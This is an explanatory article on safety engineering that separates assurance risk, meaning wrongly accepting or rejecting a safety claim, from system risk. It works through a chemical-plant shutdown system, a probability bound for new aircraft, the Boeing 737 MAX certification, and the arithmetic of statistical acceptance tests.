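# Assurance risk and system risk: accepting false and rejecting true safety claims

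## Safety claims, assurance and the two kinds of risk

People face two kinds of risk when they decide whether a hazardous system is safe enough to use. System risk is the harm that operating the system may cause. Assurance risk is the risk of accepting a false safety claim or rejecting a true one because knowledge of the system is weak or inaccurate. Both are terms in safety engineering, where owners and regulators often have to decide before a plant or an aircraft has any service record.

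For example, a chemical plant may run a reaction that can go out of control if the cooling fails. The plant's emergency shutdown system has sensors that measure temperature and pressure. When a reading crosses a limit, the system closes the feed valves and stops the reaction. Engineers call each occasion when the plant needs the system a demand. The manufacturer claims that the system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it, is at most 0.001, or one in 1,000. Even if this claim is true, the system could fail more than once in a particular run of 1,000 demands.

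The figure is realistic. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the protection of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was entirely correct, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than one in 1,000. A second, much simpler system uses no software, and either system can shut the reactor down.

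### Claims, evidence and assurance cases

The manufacturer's statement is a safety claim, which says that a system meets a stated safety requirement in a stated setting. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the first part of international standard 15026, provides the field's common vocabulary. It defines a claim as a true-false statement that limits the value of some property for a certain time and under certain conditions. For the shutdown system, the property is the probability of failure on demand and the limit is 0.001. The time might be the ten years until the owner replaces the valves, and the conditions might include a yearly valve test and the kinds of demand that this plant produces. If the owner moves the same equipment to a plant with a more corrosive product in the pipes, a new claim is needed, and the old evidence may give it little support.

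Evidence is the data that an argument for the claim relies on, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. The manufacturer might offer several thousand simulated demands on a test rig, the failure records of the same valves in other plants, and a review of the control software. None of this is a reason to believe the claim until someone explains why the simulated demands resemble real ones and why the other plants are comparable. An assurance case supplies that explanation. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, the evidence, and a structured argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument is a hierarchy. The top claim about the shutdown system might rest on smaller claims (the sensors detect every dangerous condition, the control unit sends the signal, the valves close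 in time), and each of those rests on evidence or on still smaller claims. When the top claim concerns safety, engineers often call the assurance case a safety case.

ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Confidence here is the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, which may differ from how sure anyone feels. It can be expressed as a probability. *Risk and Safety*, a guide from DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses industrial systems, explains that giving an event a 1% probability means expecting it as much as drawing the only red ball from an urn that also holds 99 blue ones. The guide adds that the number does not show the assumptions behind it. Two assessors may both give the manufacturer's claim a 95% probability even if one has spent months testing and the other has only read the brochure.

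The 2025 vocabulary defines an assurance case too strictly for practice. It requires a sound argument, meaning one with true premises from which the conclusion must follow. Taken literally, this means no false claim could ever have an assurance case. But the people who write and read these documents cannot certify that every premise is true. Rushby holds that an assurance case cannot give an absolute guarantee, since people have finite resources to cover a potentially infinite range of circumstances. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) likewise treats safety claims that a safety case justifies as fallible knowledge claims. It is more useful to define an assurance case loosely, as a structured argument, with evidence, that a claim about a system is true, even though the claim may turn out to be false.

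An assessor judges how well the evidence and argument support a safety claim, and a decision-maker accepts or rejects the claim. For the chemical plant, the assessor might be an engineer from an inspection company and the decision-maker the plant's owner or a government regulator. One organisation can fill both roles. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site writes and owns the safety case, according to *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), a notice from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's inspectors then work from its guide *Safety cases*, which refers separately to the technical assessment of the case and to the regulatory judgement. The assessor's finding is a matter of degree, while the decision is whether the plant starts up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a safety case generally makes a yes-or-no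 claim, which leaves the decision-maker asking how much confidence it deserves.

### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Nobody can be certain that the shutdown system will work on the next demand, partly because of chance and partly because of ignorance. Littlewood and Rushby call these "uncertainty in the world" and "uncertainty about the world"; the technical terms are aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. They illustrate the difference with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, and studying the coin further will not reduce this aleatory uncertainty. A real coin may not be fair, so there is also epistemic uncertainty about the probability of heads. Tossing the coin many times reduces this uncertainty, because the observed frequency of heads approaches the true probability.

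The probability of failure on demand corresponds to the coin's probability of heads. It is the share of failures in an imagined endless series of independently drawn demands. Software does the same thing every time the same conditions arise, so the randomness comes from the demands. For example, a programming fault may make the system fail whenever pressure and temperature rise together in a certain pattern, and nobody knows when the plant will next produce that pattern.

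Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, stress that this probability has a specific but unknown real value. The manufacturer's claim is therefore already true or false on the day of the decision, regardless of what anybody believes or what happens afterwards.

Suppose that the plant makes 20 demands on the system over its life. If the real probability of failure per demand is one in 2,000, half what the claim allows, the claim is true, yet the chance of at least one failure in those 20 demands is still about 1%. Among 100 such plants, the shutdown system would probably fail at one, perhaps with an explosion, even though the manufacturer's claim was true. Suppose instead that the real probability is one in 200, five times worse than the claim allows. The chance that all 20 demands pass without a failure is about 90%. Most owners of this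 bad system would retire it without seeing it fail and never learn that the claim was false.

A failure is nearly ten times as likely with the bad system as with the good one, so it is substantial evidence against the claim, while a clean record of 20 demands provides hardly any evidence. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose advance assessments proved badly wrong in service. They add that near misses and new analyses sometimes expose an error before an accident does.

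### Haugen's division of risk

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guidelines known as ISO 31000, gives the general definition of risk used across industries, which is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A new edition is in draft. The definition is very wide because an effect is any deviation from what people expected, good or bad, and the objectives may be of any kind. ISO/IEC/IEEE keep the same words but focus on bad deviations, and describe risk by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

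Odd Ivar Haugen's *Building Confidence*, a February 2025 paper from DNV's research department, divides risk into system risk, the "undesired consequences of operating a system", and assurance risk, the "risk of making wrong decisions due to weak or inaccurate knowledge". Haugen counts both accepting a false proposition and rejecting a true one as assurance risk, and remarks that the need to reduce uncertainty to avoid wrong rejection may be less obvious. The eight-page paper covers the concepts of assurance and gives this division three sentences and a footnote. It includes no error rates, no costs and no formula connecting the two risks.

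System risk concerns the losses that operation may cause and the uncertainty about whether they will occur and how bad they will be. The short definition omits this uncertainty, though Haugen mentions it elsewhere in the paper. At the chemical plant, system risk depends on how often the shutdown system is needed as well as how reliable it is. If the probability of failure is exactly one in 1,000 per demand, a plant with one demand a year would suffer a failed shutdown about once in 1,000 years, and a plant with one demand a week would suffer one about every 19 years. The manufacturer's claim is true in both plants, but the people who live nearby may find only the first tolerable. Haugen therefore argues that a system must be shown to meet its requirements and that the requirements must reflect the interests of the people it affects.

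Weak knowledge and inaccurate knowledge lead to wrong decisions in different ways. An assessor who has seen the results of only 50 test demands has weak knowledge and probably knows it, while one whose test rig never produces the dangerous pressure pattern has inaccurate knowledge and may feel sure after 50,000 demands. Assurance risk does not include bad decisions with other causes, such as when an owner knows that the claim is false but starts the plant anyway to meet a delivery date.

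The claim is true or false, and the decision-maker accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The claim is true: at most one failure in 1,000 demands | The claim is false: more failures than that |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision-maker accepts it** | Correct acceptance. The plant runs with the protection that its owner expects. | Wrong acceptance. The plant runs with weaker protection than its owner believes. |
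| **The decision-maker rejects it** | Wrong rejection. The plant stands idle, or its owner pays for a replacement that it did not need. | Correct rejection. The inadequate system stays out of service. |

Both an explosion and thirty years without an accident are possible in either cell of the upper row. Accepting a false safety claim makes an accident more likely, but not certain.

For now, rejecting a claim means declining to act on it, whether the regulator thinks a plant's shutdown system fails too often or thinks the tests have not settled the matter. Some writers separate these cases. For example, *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) lets an assessor mark a claim as uncertain when knowledge is too weak to call it true or false. Under the simpler convention used here, a regulator who sends back a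 true claim because the evidence is thin makes a wrong rejection, even if the reasoning was faultless, because the plant still does not open.

### Different remedies

To lower system risk, an owner has to change the plant or the way people use it. The owner could add a second shutdown system of a different design, as at Sizewell B, or keep less of the reacting chemical on site so that a failure would do less damage. Running the process further below its temperature limit would make demands rarer. Haugen notes that changes to the design or operating conditions affect the consequences and chance variation, but sets such changes aside because assurance is a matter of knowledge.

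Better knowledge reduces assurance risk. It can come from more tests, a more faithful test rig, a second opinion on the software, or a deliberate search for evidence against the claim. These measures improve the decision-maker's chance of choosing correctly but leave the valves unchanged, so the shutdown system is as likely to fail after the test report as before it. ISO/IEC/IEEE observe that the effort can often be worthwhile even when the estimate stays the same, because a less uncertain estimate is a better basis for a decision. However, Haugen mentions technical obstacles, ethical concerns and a shortage of statistical data, any of which may leave doubt that no assessor can remove.

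In practice, the same work often reduces both system risk and assurance risk. ISO/IEC/IEEE list review and testing among the measures that reduce risk. This is consistent with the point about the valves, because the plant becomes safer when engineers repair the faults that tests find. The repair also changes the system that was tested, so the assessor must check whether the earlier results still apply. A redesign can therefore lower system risk while temporarily raising assurance risk.

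The two risks also overlap by definition. Haugen includes lack of knowledge in system risk, along with consequences and chance variation, and concludes that stronger knowledge also reduces system risk. This is correct if risk means what a well-informed person should expect from running the plant, but not if it means the plant's physical tendency to explode. Under the first meaning, an owner who relies on the figure of one in 1,000 must also allow for the possibility that the figure is wrong, and Bishop and colleagues give a formula for how much this adds to the risk.

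## How doubt about a claim adds to the risk of the system

Bishop and colleagues calculate how much the possibility of a false safety claim adds to the risk of operating a system. Their main example is a newly certified type of aircraft, for which each flight is a demand and a failure is a catastrophe.

### The two-term bound

The calculation needs three numbers from the assessor:

- qL (L for "low") is the claimed limit. If the claim is true, the probability of an accident on each flight is at most qL.
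- qH (H for "high") is the worst case. If the claim is false, the assessor is still sure that the probability of an accident on each flight is at most qH. An assessor who can rule nothing out sets qH to 1.
- pL is the assessor's minimum confidence that the claim is true, such as 99%.

By the law of total probability, the chance of an event is the sum of its chances in each possible case, weighted by the probability of that case. Here the claim is either true or false, so:

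chance of an accident = P(true) × (chance if true) + P(false) × (chance if false)

The chance of an accident is at most qL if the claim is true and at most qH if it is false. The assessor's confidence is at least pL, and any extra confidence would only move weight from the worse case to the better one. The total is therefore highest when the confidence is exactly pL, which gives the bound:

chance of an accident on the next flight ≤ pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

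Bishop and colleagues set qL at one in a billion, pL at 99% and qH at one in 1,000. The claimed figure, qL, is typical of aviation. Rushby explains in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) that guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses about one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. Nobody should expect such a failure in the whole life of all aircraft of one type.

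With these inputs, the case where the claim is true contributes 0.99 × one in a billion, or about one in a billion. The case where it is false contributes 0.01 × one in 1,000, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false.

The bound of one in 100,000 is the highest average failure probability that fits what the assessor knows, not the aircraft's real probability. The real probability is either below one in a billion or somewhere between that and one in 1,000, and nobody knows which. The inputs are also not estimates for real airliners. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At one in 100,000, that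 many flights would have had 25 to 30 fatal crashes. However, the worldwide average includes many older types with long service records, while the bound describes the first flights of a new type.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes the inputs of the aircraft example.

| | qL | pL | qH | Bound per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
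| Claim 1,000 times stricter | 1 in a trillion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fewer wrong claims | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Milder worst case | 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Fewer wrong claims and a milder worst case | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| No limit on the worst case | 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 | 1 in 100 |

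Even a claim that the aircraft never fails would lower the original bound by only about 0.01% if the assessor were still only 99% sure of it. A manufacturer would do better to look for mistakes in its existing argument. But greater confidence alone cannot bring the bound down to the claimed figure. Even to keep the risk added by doubt to one in a billion, with the same worst case, the assessor would have to be 99.9999% sure, or wrong about only one such claim in a million.

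Making a claim stricter lowers the bound more when the original claim is modest. Suppose the assessor of the chemical plant's shutdown system is 95% sure that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and certain that it fails at most once in 100. The bound is then 1.45 in 1,000. With one demand a week, the owner should plan for a failed shutdown about every 13 years, compared with 19 if the claim were certain. If the manufacturer could claim at most one failure in 10,000 demands and the assessor were still 95% sure, the bound would fall to about 0.6 in 1,000. But a stricter claim usually needs more evidence to justify the same confidence.

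The design can make the worst case milder. Bishop and colleagues point out that further layers of defence reduce the danger from an excessive claim about the first. A fallback claim, which covers the possibility that the main claim is false, can also make the worst case milder. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the aircraft meets one in a million if it fails to meet one in a billion. The bound then falls from one in 100,000 to about one in a million, although the assessor is no surer of the main claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, suggests a similar "chain of confidence" that joins a firm judgement about the 99% to a cautious one about the remaining 1%.

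Rushby's 2017 paper uses a simpler version, in which the claim is that the system has no faults. A faultless system never fails, so the risk is the probability that the system is faulty multiplied by the probability that a faulty system fails. According to Rushby, early nuclear regulators assumed that a protection system was faulty and typically required extensive tests to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that it was faultless, much cheaper tests for one in 100 would have given the same result. Aviation guidance seems to make the opposite assumption, that a faulty system will certainly fail. Meeting a target of one in a billion would then require 99.9999999% confidence that the system is faultless, which Rushby calls "completely implausible".

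### Where the numbers could come from

Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. They cite the FAA's accident and incident data and its airworthiness directives, which order operators to correct faults in aircraft already in service. Their two-page paper gives no rates from these records.

To estimate pL, an assessor could find the share of comparable claims that later proved false. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are false, the assessor would need to check about 300 claims and find no false ones. Comparable claims may be hard to find for a new technology, and many directives deal with problems that don't contradict any safety claim.

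False claims can also go unnoticed. Rushby reports that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights. An aircraft type with a failure probability of one in 100 million per flight, ten times worse than a claim of one in a billion, would have a better than even chance of making that many flights without a failure. The errors that are hardest to detect add the least to the bound. If a type failed once in 1,000 flights, a busy airline would find out within weeks.

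The same records could inform qH if someone compared the failure rate in service with the claimed rate for each claim that proved false. However, future cases may be worse than any recorded so far, so an assessor who relies on the worst recorded case is making another claim that could be false. Accident-free operation can gradually lower the bound, but it cannot inform the decision to allow the first flights.

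### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX exposed a false safety claim, and several official investigations traced how the FAA came to accept it. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and, in some conditions, tended to push the nose up when it was already high relative to the airflow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilted the horizontal tail surface, or stabiliser, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted on a single sensor's reading. If the pilots reversed the movement and the reading stayed high, the software moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

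The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. It accepted Boeing's classification of an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major hazard might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload, but the rating implied that they would cope. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the FAA's decision in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

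The rating also determined how much proof Boeing had to supply. According to the figures in Rushby's paper, a failure with this rating is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. Indonesia's accident investigators wrote in their final report, in a passage quoted by the aviation website AirInsight, that because of the rating Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses of how component failures could lead to the activation.

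Boeing based the rating on assumptions about pilots that FAA guidance allowed. It assumed that they would easily recognise the unwanted movement and could overcome it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to remove the extra force on the control column and would follow memorised procedures.

Boeing tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In the real aircraft, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots had only one problem to recognise, so the tests gave no evidence of how crews would respond to all these alarms at once.

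On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each push until the last few. All 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the electric control of the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar fault, killing 157 people. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

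The investigations disagree about whether Boeing tested the full movement that MCAS could command. Boeing told the NTSB that the simulator sessions included movement up to the maximum. But the Indonesian report, as quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, up to 0.81 degrees, and no repeated activations. Boeing had raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. In either case, the tests omitted the alarms.

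JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety analyses as MCAS changed, and that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess Boeing's work independently. The decision to remove information about MCAS from the draft manual for pilots also made it hard for the FAA's training specialists to judge what pilots needed to learn.

The false safety claim was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including the crew's performance, and does not rank them.

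The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) observe that Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. This may be true even though the aircraft was unsafe. Compliance is evidence of safety only if the rules cover the ways in which an aircraft can fail, and these rules allowed an untested assumption about pilots.

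Making the computer more reliable would have done little to lower the bound, because the error was about how dangerous an activation would be. The safety issues the FAA (2022) later listed include the original MCAS design's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser. These features made the wrong assumption about pilots far more dangerous, so correcting them lowers qH even if some doubt about pilots remains. The case also shows a weakness of the bound, which has no check for overconfidence in its inputs. An assessor who shared Boeing's assumptions in 2017 might have set pL very high and obtained a reassuring result.

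### Assurance deficits and assurance uncertainty

Such errors come from a lack of knowledge. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, define an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. The missing simulator test was an assurance deficit. An assessor can list deficits and deal with them one at a time, but until someone fills a gap, nobody knows whether the missing evidence will support or contradict the claim.

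*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. One form it can take is not knowing how much a system's estimated failure rate differs from its actual rate in operation. Assurance uncertainty is the overall result of the deficits. Assurance risk also includes the decision to accept or reject a claim, because incomplete testing or an uncertain estimate does no harm until someone relies on it to make that decision.

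### Whether assurance risk is part of system risk

The bound suggests that assurance risk is part of system risk. If an owner accepts a false claim, the harm comes from the system's accidents, which the bound already includes. DNV's definition of risk supports this view, because it covers incomplete knowledge of what will happen, how often and how severely.

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, treat doubt about whether a system meets its specifications as the source of risk, and argue that certainty would reduce the risk to zero. This holds only if the specifications permit no failures. Someone who was certain of the shutdown system's claim would still face up to one failure in 1,000 demands. McGeorge and Glomsrud nevertheless separate uncertainty about how a system behaves from doubt about the claims made for it. In their example of a self-navigating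 ferry, they include uncertainty about the ferry's distance from other vessels in a model of the ferry. Their assurance argument deals only with whether people can rely on the stated distance, including its stated uncertainty.

Assurance risk can have its own remedies and still be part of the total risk, so a difference in remedies is not a strong reason to separate it from system risk. The remedies also overlap. Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to deal with an assurance deficit. Two of them change the system or its use, by adding a hardware backup when nobody can show that the software is safe enough or by restricting the conditions of operation. The other two improve the argument or the evidence. In the bound, a backup lowers qH and favourable evidence raises pL, and both reduce the same sum.

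However, evidence reduces harm less directly than a backup does. Suppose that a test passes every good aircraft design and catches half of the bad ones. In the original example, a pass cuts the doubt from 1% to about 0.5% and halves the bound, while a failed test raises the bound to one in 1,000. The average bound, weighted by the probability of each result, is still one in 100,000. The test makes passengers safer only if the decision-maker rejects a design that fails it. This is a better reason to treat assurance risk as a separate concept, because it concerns the quality of a choice, while the bound describes only what happens if the aircraft flies.

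A second reason is that a false claim about a design affects every copy. Suppose two fleets each make 10,000 flights, with an average accident risk of one in 100,000 per flight. In one fleet, accidents are independent, so there is about a 10% chance of at least one accident and very little chance of several. In the other, all the risk comes from a 1% chance that the shared design fails on average once every 1,000 flights. There is then a 99% chance of no accidents and a 1% chance of about ten, unless someone grounds the fleet first. The expected number of accidents is 0.1 for both fleets, but a regulator might well prefer one to the other.

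Rushby's formula for the shared-design case implies that if an assessor is 90% confident that a design has no faults, the chance that the fleet never suffers a failure is at least 90%, however many flights it makes. But a regulator who approves ten such designs should expect one of them to be faulty. These examples show that a single expected value leaves out important information. Assurance risk could still be part of system risk, because a full description of system risk could include the chance of ten accidents.

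Haugen counts wrong rejection as assurance risk, but the bound leaves it out because the bound covers only the operation of the system. Suppose that the chemical plant's existing shutdown system fails once in 100 demands, and a regulator wrongly rejects a replacement that fails once in 2,000. The unused replacement harms nobody, so its system risk is zero, but the people near the plant still live with a system that fails 20 times as often. This extra danger is part of the old system's risk, so a calculation of the replacement's risk will not include it. In other cases, the loss is money or production, and there may be no accident.

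Assurance risk and system risk therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Both include the expected harm from accepting a false claim. System risk also includes accidents that occur even though the claim is true, while assurance risk also includes the losses from rejecting a true claim, which are not part of the risk of operating the rejected system.

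## How often a safety test makes each error

A regulator might judge the claim for the chemical plant's shutdown system by a fixed rule, such as accepting the system only if it passes every trial in a test. The regulator can then use simple mathematics to calculate the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one. Statisticians and telephone engineers developed this method in the 1920s and 1930s, when they worked out how to make decisions from samples.

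### Names for the two errors

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) doubted that probability theory alone could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would seldom lead people wrong in the long run. Such a rule can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one, just as a court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control both errors, but that the investigator had to decide on the balance between them.

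Their method is to limit how often a rule rejects a true hypothesis and then, among the rules within that limit, to choose the one that accepts a false hypothesis least often. In one example, they used five measurements to test whether a quantity varied more than expected, and compared rules that would each reject a true hypothesis 1% of the time. When the real spread was double the expected one, the best rule accepted the false hypothesis 42% of the time, and a less suitable rule 49%. A better analysis of the same evidence can therefore reduce one error without increasing the other. In a test of the shutdown system with independent demands, however, the number of failures contains all the useful information.

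Engineers at Bell Laboratories had a similar problem with deliveries of telephone parts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) explained how to accept or reject whole batches by inspecting samples, protecting the buyer against bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. The American Society for Quality credits Harold Dodge and his colleagues with developing the ideas of consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad batch, and producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good one. For safety claims, these correspond to the chances of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one, although a wrong rejection can also harm the public.

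In statistics, rejecting a true starting hypothesis is a type I error, and accepting a false one is a type II error. The labels depend on which hypothesis the tester starts from.

| Starting hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe enough | Wrong rejection of the safety claim | Wrong acceptance of the safety claim |
| The system is not safe enough | Wrong acceptance of the safety claim | Wrong rejection of the safety claim |

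In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli start from the hypothesis that the system is reliable enough, so their type I error is the producer's risk. A regulator who presumes that a system is dangerous until its manufacturer proves otherwise would call the consumer's risk the type I error.

A low type I error rate can make a weak test look strict. Suppose a tester presumes that the shutdown system is safe and rejects it only if it fails at least once in 50 demands. A system that just meets the limit of one failure in 1,000 would fail this test about 5% of the time, so the tester can truthfully report a type I error rate of no more than 5%. But a system that fails once in 200 demands, five times more often than the claim allows, would pass 78% of the time. The terms "wrong acceptance" and "wrong rejection" avoid this confusion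 because they always refer to the safety claim.

### A test that allows no failures

Suppose that the regulator will accept the claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands only if the system passes a long series of test demands without a single failure. The demands must be independent, which means that the tester draws each one at random from the kinds that the plant produces. If the system fails with probability p on each demand, it passes one demand with probability 1 − p. The chance that it passes n demands in a row is:

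chance of passing the test = (1 − p)ⁿ

A system at the limit, with p equal to 0.001, has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 demands. Any system that makes the claim false fails more often than this, so it has a smaller chance of passing. The system that fails once in 200 demands would pass about one such test in 10 billion. The regulator can therefore be sure that the test will accept a false claim at most 1% of the time, however bad the system is.

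The test also rejects many good systems. If a system fails once in 2,000 demands, half as often as the claim allows, the test rejects it about 90% of the time. If it fails once in 10,000 demands, ten times better than required, it still has about a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 demands and being rejected. Even a system a hundred times better than required is rejected about 4.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a manufacturer would have to build a system about 90 times better than required.

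On a test rig that produces one demand a minute, 4,603 demands take a little over three days. If the regulator waited for real demands at a plant that has one a week, the test would take 88 years.

### Trading one error for the other

The regulator can reject fewer good systems by allowing some failures. The table gives the error rates for four versions of the test. A system "at the limit" is just bad enough to make the claim false, which makes it the hardest kind of bad system to detect.

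| Test demands | Failures allowed | Accepts a system at the limit | Rejects a system 10 times better | Rejects a system 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,603 | 0 | 1% | 37% | 4.5% |
| 4,603 | 1 | 5.6% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| 6,636 | 1 | 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 11,601 | 4 | 1% | 0.7% | almost never |

Allowing one failure in 4,603 demands makes the test more lenient without adding evidence. It cuts wrong rejections of the ten-times-better system from 37% to 7.8%, but makes wrong acceptance more than five times as likely. To allow one failure and still keep wrong acceptance at 1%, the regulator needs about 2,000 more demands. With about 11,600 demands and four failures allowed, neither error rate exceeds 1% for these two systems.

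A longer test reduces both errors only if it also allows more failures. If the regulator ran 11,600 demands and still allowed no failures, the test would almost never accept a false claim, but it would reject the ten-times-better system 69% of the time. Lengthening a test without reconsidering how many failures to allow may make it stricter without making it much better at telling good systems from bad.

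A test also needs more demands when the good and bad systems have similar failure rates. The regulator would need about 63,000 demands to tell a system that fails once in 2,000 demands from one that fails once in 1,000, with at most a 1% chance of each error. No test of finite length can reliably separate a system just inside the limit from one just outside it, so the regulator has to decide how much better than the requirement a system should be before rejecting it counts as a serious mistake. Stopping a test as soon as the results are clear can reduce the number of demands.

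Allowing failures is less natural for a safety system than for a batch of telephone parts, because when a shutdown system fails in a test, its engineers will want to repair the fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a software repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

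A manufacturer that restarts the no-failure test after each repair gets several chances to pass. If the repairs don't improve the system and it stays just outside the limit, it has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. A regulator who sees only the successful attempt would think the chance was 1%. Repairs often improve a system, but with diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini present for a command and control program, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total test time rose nearly twelvefold, because the faults that caused the most frequent failures tended to show up first.

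### The share of decisions that are wrong

The share of accepted systems that are bad depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of bad systems among those that manufacturers submit. A 1% chance of accepting a system at the limit therefore does not mean that 1% of accepted systems are bad.

Suppose that manufacturers submit 1,000 shutdown systems, all with the same claim. Of these, 800 fail once in 10,000 demands and 200 fail slightly more than once in 1,000, so 80% of the claims are true. The regulator gives each system the test of 4,603 demands with no failures allowed. On average, the results are:

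| | Test accepts | Test rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 505 | 295 | 800 |
| Claim is false | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

About 0.4% of acceptances are wrong (2 of 507), compared with about 60% of rejections (295 of 493). A system that fails this test is therefore more likely to be good than bad. The regulator's rule is still reasonable if wrong acceptances are much worse than wrong rejections.

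If the mix were reversed, with 200 true claims and 800 false ones, about 6% of the acceptances and 8.5% of the rejections would be wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were true, the test would accept about six good systems and ten bad ones, so most acceptances would be wrong even though each bad system would still have only a 1% chance of being accepted.

Passing the test therefore does not by itself justify 99% confidence in the claim. In the original mix, an assessor who knows nothing else about a system should be 80% confident before the test and about 99.6% confident after it passes. In Bishop and colleagues' bound, pL is the confidence that the claim is true, so it should take the second value. An assessor who used 99% simply because the test has a 1% error rate would be too cautious here and far too optimistic if most submitted systems were bad.

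A third figure is the number of false acceptances as a share of all the items inspected, which equals the share of bad items multiplied by the chance of accepting a bad one. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), a paper on automated inspection, uses this measure. For the shutdown systems it is 20% of 1%, or two in every 1,000 submissions. A writer could therefore report the same test's "false acceptance rate" as 0.2%, 0.4% or 1%, so the reader needs to know what the writer divided by.

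Regulators rarely know the base rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that a manufacturer's record is weak evidence when it is short. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a development method, and all n earlier products of that method met their requirements, the estimated chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the earlier ones and that someone has confirmed that the earlier ones succeeded.

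### Audit risk

Financial auditors use a similar term, "audit risk", but it covers only one of the errors. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines it as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when a company's accounts are materially misstated, meaning wrong enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on them. In most cases this would be a clean opinion on bad accounts. The standard explicitly excludes the risk of calling good accounts misstated, which it describes as "ordinarily insignificant". An auditing *Glossary* (2009) also limits "assurance engagement risk" to the first error, whereas Haugen's similarly named "assurance risk" includes both.

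The standard does not explain why the excluded risk is small, but this is plausibly because a company facing an unfavourable opinion can usually produce more records to show that its accounts are correct. The manufacturer of a rejected shutdown system can also offer more evidence, but that may take months of testing. The risk of wrong rejection is significant with the no-failure test.

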